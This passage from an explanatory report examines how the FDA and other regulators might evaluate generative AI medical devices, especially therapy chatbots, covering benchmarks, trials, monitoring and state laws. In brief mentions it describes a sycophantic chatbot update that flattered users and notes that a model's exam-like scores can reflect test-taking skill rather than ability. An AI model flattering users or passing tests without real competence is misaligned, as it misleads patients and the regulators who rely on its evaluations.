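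That last suggestion amounts to a non-inferiority trial, in which researchers could randomly assign patients to Therabot with its staff or Therabot alone. If depression scores have a standard deviation of about five points and the margin is one point, the trial would need about 525 people in each group, five times the group size in the original Therabot trial. Even a trial of that size would be far too small to compare the two versions' rates of failure to detect patients in serious danger.

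For patients aged 21 or younger, the committee wanted strict limits on use, continuous oversight by clinicians and designs suited to each age group. Members were very uncomfortable with any non-prescription or autonomous use by young people. They acknowledged that many cannot get care, but worried that poorer children would be left with chatbots while others saw clinicians.

### The discussion paper of August 2026

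On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. It is not draft or final guidance, proposes no change of policy, and leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to do what it describes. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, points out that the FDA published a similar paper on AI in 2019 and that the main guidance came years later.

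Testers usually check software on a representative sample of its inputs and outputs. The FDA is considering a new approach because a generative device may have too many of both for this to work, according to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

The FDA's discussion paper ranks risk along two axes. The first is how independently the software acts, which ranges from giving information, to directing the user towards an action, to taking action itself with or without supervision. The second is how much harm would follow if someone relied on a wrong output. In the FDA's examples, reported in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low-risk and advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital is high-risk, although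 the software only provides information in both cases. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make advice less directive. Sending everyone to hospital also counts as a harm.

A conversation can also move along the first axis, for example from general facts about insomnia to instructions to stop taking a medicine, so the FDA would judge whole, realistic conversations. A general-purpose chatbot has no single place on the grid, because its users may discuss both poison ivy and chest pain.

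### Ten elements of benchmarking

The FDA compares its approach to the assessment of doctors, who take exams and work under supervision because nobody can test them on every possible patient. The first stage is benchmarking without patients. The FDA would choose from ten elements according to the device's use and risk.

| Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|
| Recognising danger | Whether the device notices an emergency in time, and whether it raises false alarms |
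| Staying within its role | Whether pressure or a long conversation draws it outside its purpose, and whether it refuses too much |
| Knowing its limits | False confidence, and failure to defer to a clinician |
| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions and special groups of patients |
| Gathering information | Good follow-up questions, and no rush to a conclusion |
| Calculation | Correct doses and units |
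| Communication | Clear language, empathy and no coercion |
| Reliability | Consistent answers when the same question is repeated or reworded |
| Performance across groups | Results by dialect, accent, literacy and demographic group |
| Acting as an agent | Safe planning, and a human check before any irreversible step |

These tests would apply to the finished product in the form patients will use, whereas many mental-health benchmarks test only the underlying model. The graders, whether people or a language model, would have to be independent of both the device maker and the underlying model's developer.

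All ten elements concern what the device writes or does, so a device could do well on every one and still leave its users lonelier. The comparison with doctors also has limits. Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist, told the 2025 committee about research suggesting that language models' answers often reflect skill at taking tests rather than real reasoning. If so, an exam score is weaker evidence about a model than about a doctor.

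### Five steps of clinical confirmation

The second stage uses clinical settings or real patients' data. The FDA lists five approaches in order of rigour, and a maker might need only the less rigorous ones. For chatbots, the approaches differ mainly in whether a patient can respond to what the device writes.

| Approach | What happens | Can patients respond to the device? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The device answers inputs from past patients | No |
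| Shadow deployment | The device runs during real care, but its outputs stay hidden | No |
| Standardised patients | Trained actors talk to the device | Only actors can |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge the device's work on real cases | Only if the cases come from actual use |
| Prospective study | Researchers give the device to patients and follow them, sometimes in a randomised trial | Yes |

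Shadow deployment works well for software that reads scans, since the software's output does not change the scan. It works poorly for a therapy chatbot because patients who never see the first reply cannot respond to it, so the test never covers the long conversations in which many failures occur. Tests with actors could also miss the problems that real people had in the Oxford study, because actors know the symptoms they are supposed to describe.

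The FDA says a prospective study might not always be necessary. That is reasonable for a tool that drafts notes for a doctor, who can correct them. For the depression chatbot in the committee's scenario, only a prospective study could show whether patients got better or worse. Covington notes that the paper does not specify how much testing the FDA would expect for each level of risk.

For replies that have no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". Most of these patients would have had neither. The imagined patient in 2025 had refused therapy, so the realistic alternative was no therapy. A chatbot could still help that patient even if it falls short of the median therapist. Using it for four hours a night could also harm the patient, even if it writes like a good therapist.

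### Whether monitoring can make up for weaker evidence before release

The most disputed question is whether the FDA should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device in return for more monitoring after release (quoted in Axios, *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*, 2026). The monitoring might include repeating the benchmarks, having clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and checking whether performance drifts.

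Innolitics argues strongly for monitoring after release. It says a study done months before launch, before the company has earned anything, tests only one version on one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics has a stake because it sells engineering and regulatory services to device makers, who would save money. The American Hospital Association made a similar case in comments on an earlier FDA consultation, suggesting that detailed monitoring plans could speed up clearance, according to 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight*.

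Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer group, took the opposite view at the 2025 hearing. He warned that the FDA too often approves products first and looks into problems later, and he wanted makers to address drift before approval. Zuckerman doubted that an understaffed agency could keep up with products that change constantly. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, a post on a law firm's blog, Lenz (2026) writes that FDA guidance already allows this trade for some devices, but that in her experience the agency has been reluctant to make it.

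Accepting uncertainty about a device's safety is much easier to defend if the first release is limited. Suppose a trial of 1,500 patients finds no cases of a harm that hardly ever happens otherwise. By the rule of three, the device could still harm as many as 1 user in 500. If the maker then gave it to 100,000 people at once, up to about 200 could be harmed. If the maker began with 5,000 people and followed every one of them, up to about 10 could be harmed. If none were, the combined data would lower the upper limit to about 1 in 2,200.

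However, the maker would have to follow the patients, and all three kinds of monitoring in the FDA's list examine the device's outputs. Accepting less evidence from trials in exchange for more graded transcripts would replace evidence about people with a surrogate outcome. Makers of medical devices must already report certain adverse events to the FDA, but patients and clinicians need not, and nobody is likely to report a patient who slowly withdraws from friends. At the 2025 hearing, two speakers from the consultancy Healthsperien proposed a national registry to track long-term outcomes, which would better address the uncertainty the FDA is considering.

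### Predetermined change control plans

A device maker normally needs a new FDA review before it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA authorise some changes in advance. The maker describes each planned change, how it will test the result and what the device must achieve to pass. If the updated device passes, the maker can release it without another application. Covington reports that the FDA accepted the first such plans in 2020, several years before Congress gave it explicit authority.

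For an adaptive device, FDA staff would look at how specific the plan is, what limits apply to automatic updates, how the maker will track performance and how users will learn of changes. A plan for the depression chatbot could easily cover a new crisis-line number or shorter replies. Replacing the underlying model is harder to cover, because nobody can list in advance every change in how the chatbot will talk to patients.

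A harmful update can satisfy a change control plan if the plan's tests miss the harm. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, for example, would have satisfied a plan built on the tests it had passed. A safer plan would also require a randomised comparison of the new model with the old one, using outcomes that a chatbot cannot easily improve by flattering users.

Many small companies also build their products on another company's model, and that company may change it without telling them. The FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information with the agency, including promises to give notice of updates. Such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), and device makers would still have to show that their own products are safe. The FDA recognises that model developers have "limited incentive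 to disclose". Device makers can protect themselves better with a contract that keeps the model fixed until they have tested its replacement.

### The dispute over the FDA's ideas

The FDA had received more than 500 comments offering competing advice by early November, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the comments came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies.

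In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but wants objective criteria and worked examples, because two companies could now place similar devices in different parts of the grid. It warns that sharp boundaries would lead companies to design around the categories instead of the risks. It also objects to the word "competency", which might suggest that software has human-like general ability, and prefers tests of specific tasks. These are sensible points, though the Chamber represents device makers and model developers who would have to meet the requirements.

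The Chamber's other main request is that the FDA not presume a device is riskier because patients use it directly. This request is less convincing. The FDA is considering this presumption because patients may be less able to tell whether an answer is reliable. The Oxford study supports that concern, since ordinary people often failed to pick out the correct suggestions from what the chatbots told them.

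Providers are more concerned about who is responsible when something goes wrong. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups want the FDA to hold developers accountable for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate their own products. Providers also have an interest in limiting their own liability. Andrew Trister of the health-technology company Verily told the 2025 committee that the organisations that deploy AI usually bear the liability, rather than its developers. The providers' argument is still strong for chatbots, because a doctor who prescribes one cannot read every conversation.

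Developers of therapy chatbots disagree about how strict the rules should be. Nicholas Jacobson, whose team built Therabot, told the 2025 committee that developers should be mainly responsible when their tools directly cause harm. He also warned against rules that tie each product to one diagnosis or require a prescription, because many patients have several conditions and millions of people already use unregulated chatbots. Smaller companies at the hearing complained of slow reviews and high costs, and some asked for faster routes to market. Faster routes would help these companies survive but would not by themselves produce better evidence.

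Patient advocates worry more about products that the FDA does not review. Sneha Dave of Generation Patient, which represents young adults with chronic illness, asked the agency in 2025 to regulate AI companions as medical devices and to collect long-term data on them. Ruttenberg (2026), in *The FDA Is Asking the Public How to Regulate AI Medical Devices*, objects that the discussion paper never mentions neurodivergent users. The omission could matter because a test of performance across groups covers only the groups its designers include.

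At the hearing, two speakers from MIT wanted companies to let independent researchers, clinicians and patients test their systems. Patricia Areán, a former division director at the US National Institute of Mental Health, argued that if a chatbot develops a new therapeutic strategy, researchers should test that strategy in its own trial. An open-ended chatbot may improvise a new approach in any conversation, so developers could meet this requirement only by restricting what the chatbot does.

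Some disagreement predates the paper. After the committee's first meeting on generative AI in 2024, the device makers' association AdvaMed said that the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology said that the agency's review routes needed updating (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI*).

### UpDoc and the FDA's pilot

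On 23 December 2025 the FDA cleared, through its 510(k) route, an UpDoc product that patients talk to through a language model. Innolitics describes it as a narrow function that works under a clinician's supervision. The language model handles the conversation, while a fixed protocol determines the medical decisions.

Reviewers can check a fixed protocol line by line, much as they can read the lessons in a digital therapeutic. In a therapy chatbot, the conversation is the treatment, so UpDoc's clearance is of little help in predicting what evidence such a product would need. News reports also conflict on whether any regulated generative devices are in use. MedTech Dive reported in autumn 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, which is consistent with the clearance only if UpDoc's product was not yet on sale or the reporter did not count it.

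The FDA has also created a way for some digital devices to reach patients before authorisation. In December 2025 it announced a pilot called TEMPO, linked to a Medicare programme that pays for technology-supported care of chronic conditions, including depression and anxiety. The FDA planned to choose up to about ten makers in each of four areas of medicine. While these makers take part, the FDA does not intend to enforce certain requirements, including authorisation before release, and the makers must collect and report data on how their devices perform.

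This approach resembles Germany's provisional listings, and its value will depend on the comparisons that makers can draw. The Medicare programme ties part of its payments to measured improvement in patients. But people on Therabot's waiting list improved too. If a therapy chatbot joined the pilot and its makers reported only that patients improved, the FDA could not tell how much of the improvement the product caused.

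### Rules in Britain, the European Union and US states

Britain and the European Union also decide whether software is a medical device by the purpose its maker gives it, so their device rules usually don't cover general-purpose chatbots. Makers of medical devices must evaluate them clinically, but they can sometimes rely on published studies instead of running a new trial. Makers of the lowest-risk devices can certify the products themselves. Since June 2025, Britain's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), has required makers to monitor their devices more actively after release.

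The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service in England, asks for more evidence about outcomes. Under its standards for digital health products, it expects the maker of a product that treats a condition to show that the product delivers its claimed benefits, preferably through a study with a comparison group. The standards are not law, but they help the health service decide what to buy. As in Germany, much of the pressure for outcome evidence comes from those who pay. US insurers are also coming to expect such evidence. Bradley Karlin of the US health research agency ARPA-H told the 2025 committee that payers now expect evidence from real-world use as well as from trials.

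Laws that cover general-purpose or companion chatbots mostly require safeguards. The table lists the main duties, showing state laws as passed in 2025.

| Rules | Products covered | Evidence about users' outcomes | Main safeguards or disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device law | Products whose makers intend a medical use | Usually, for products that treat a mental illness | Warnings, labels and adverse-event reports |
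| MHRA and EU device rules | The same | Clinical evaluation, which may use existing studies | Risk management and monitoring |
| NICE standards | Digital products for the health service | Yes, for products that treat a condition, but not legally binding | Safety and data standards |
| EU AI Act | Most chatbots | No | Tell people they are talking to AI; no manipulation that causes significant harm |
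| California and New York | Companion chatbots | No | A plan for users who express suicidal thoughts, and reminders that the chatbot is not human |
| Illinois | AI that provides therapy | No | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy |
| Utah | Mental-health chatbots | No, but makers can gain legal protection by testing | Disclosure, and limits on advertising and on the sale of users' data |

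The Illinois law makes no exception for a chatbot that has done well in a trial. It protects people from untested therapy, but it gives companies little reason to find out whether a chatbot could treat people safely in Illinois.

Utah's law comes closest to a safety claim. A chatbot's maker can defend itself in some legal cases if, among other things, it tested the chatbot before release and regularly afterwards to ensure its output poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist. The comparator is therefore a licensed therapist's care, and the margin for extra risk is zero. But the standard concerns risk from the chatbot's output, so a company could try to meet it by grading transcripts, without following any users.

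Starting in July 2027, California will require operators of companion chatbots to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. Operators must also use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts. The number of referrals does not show whether users came to harm, so the state would also need some record of what happened to them after they were referred.
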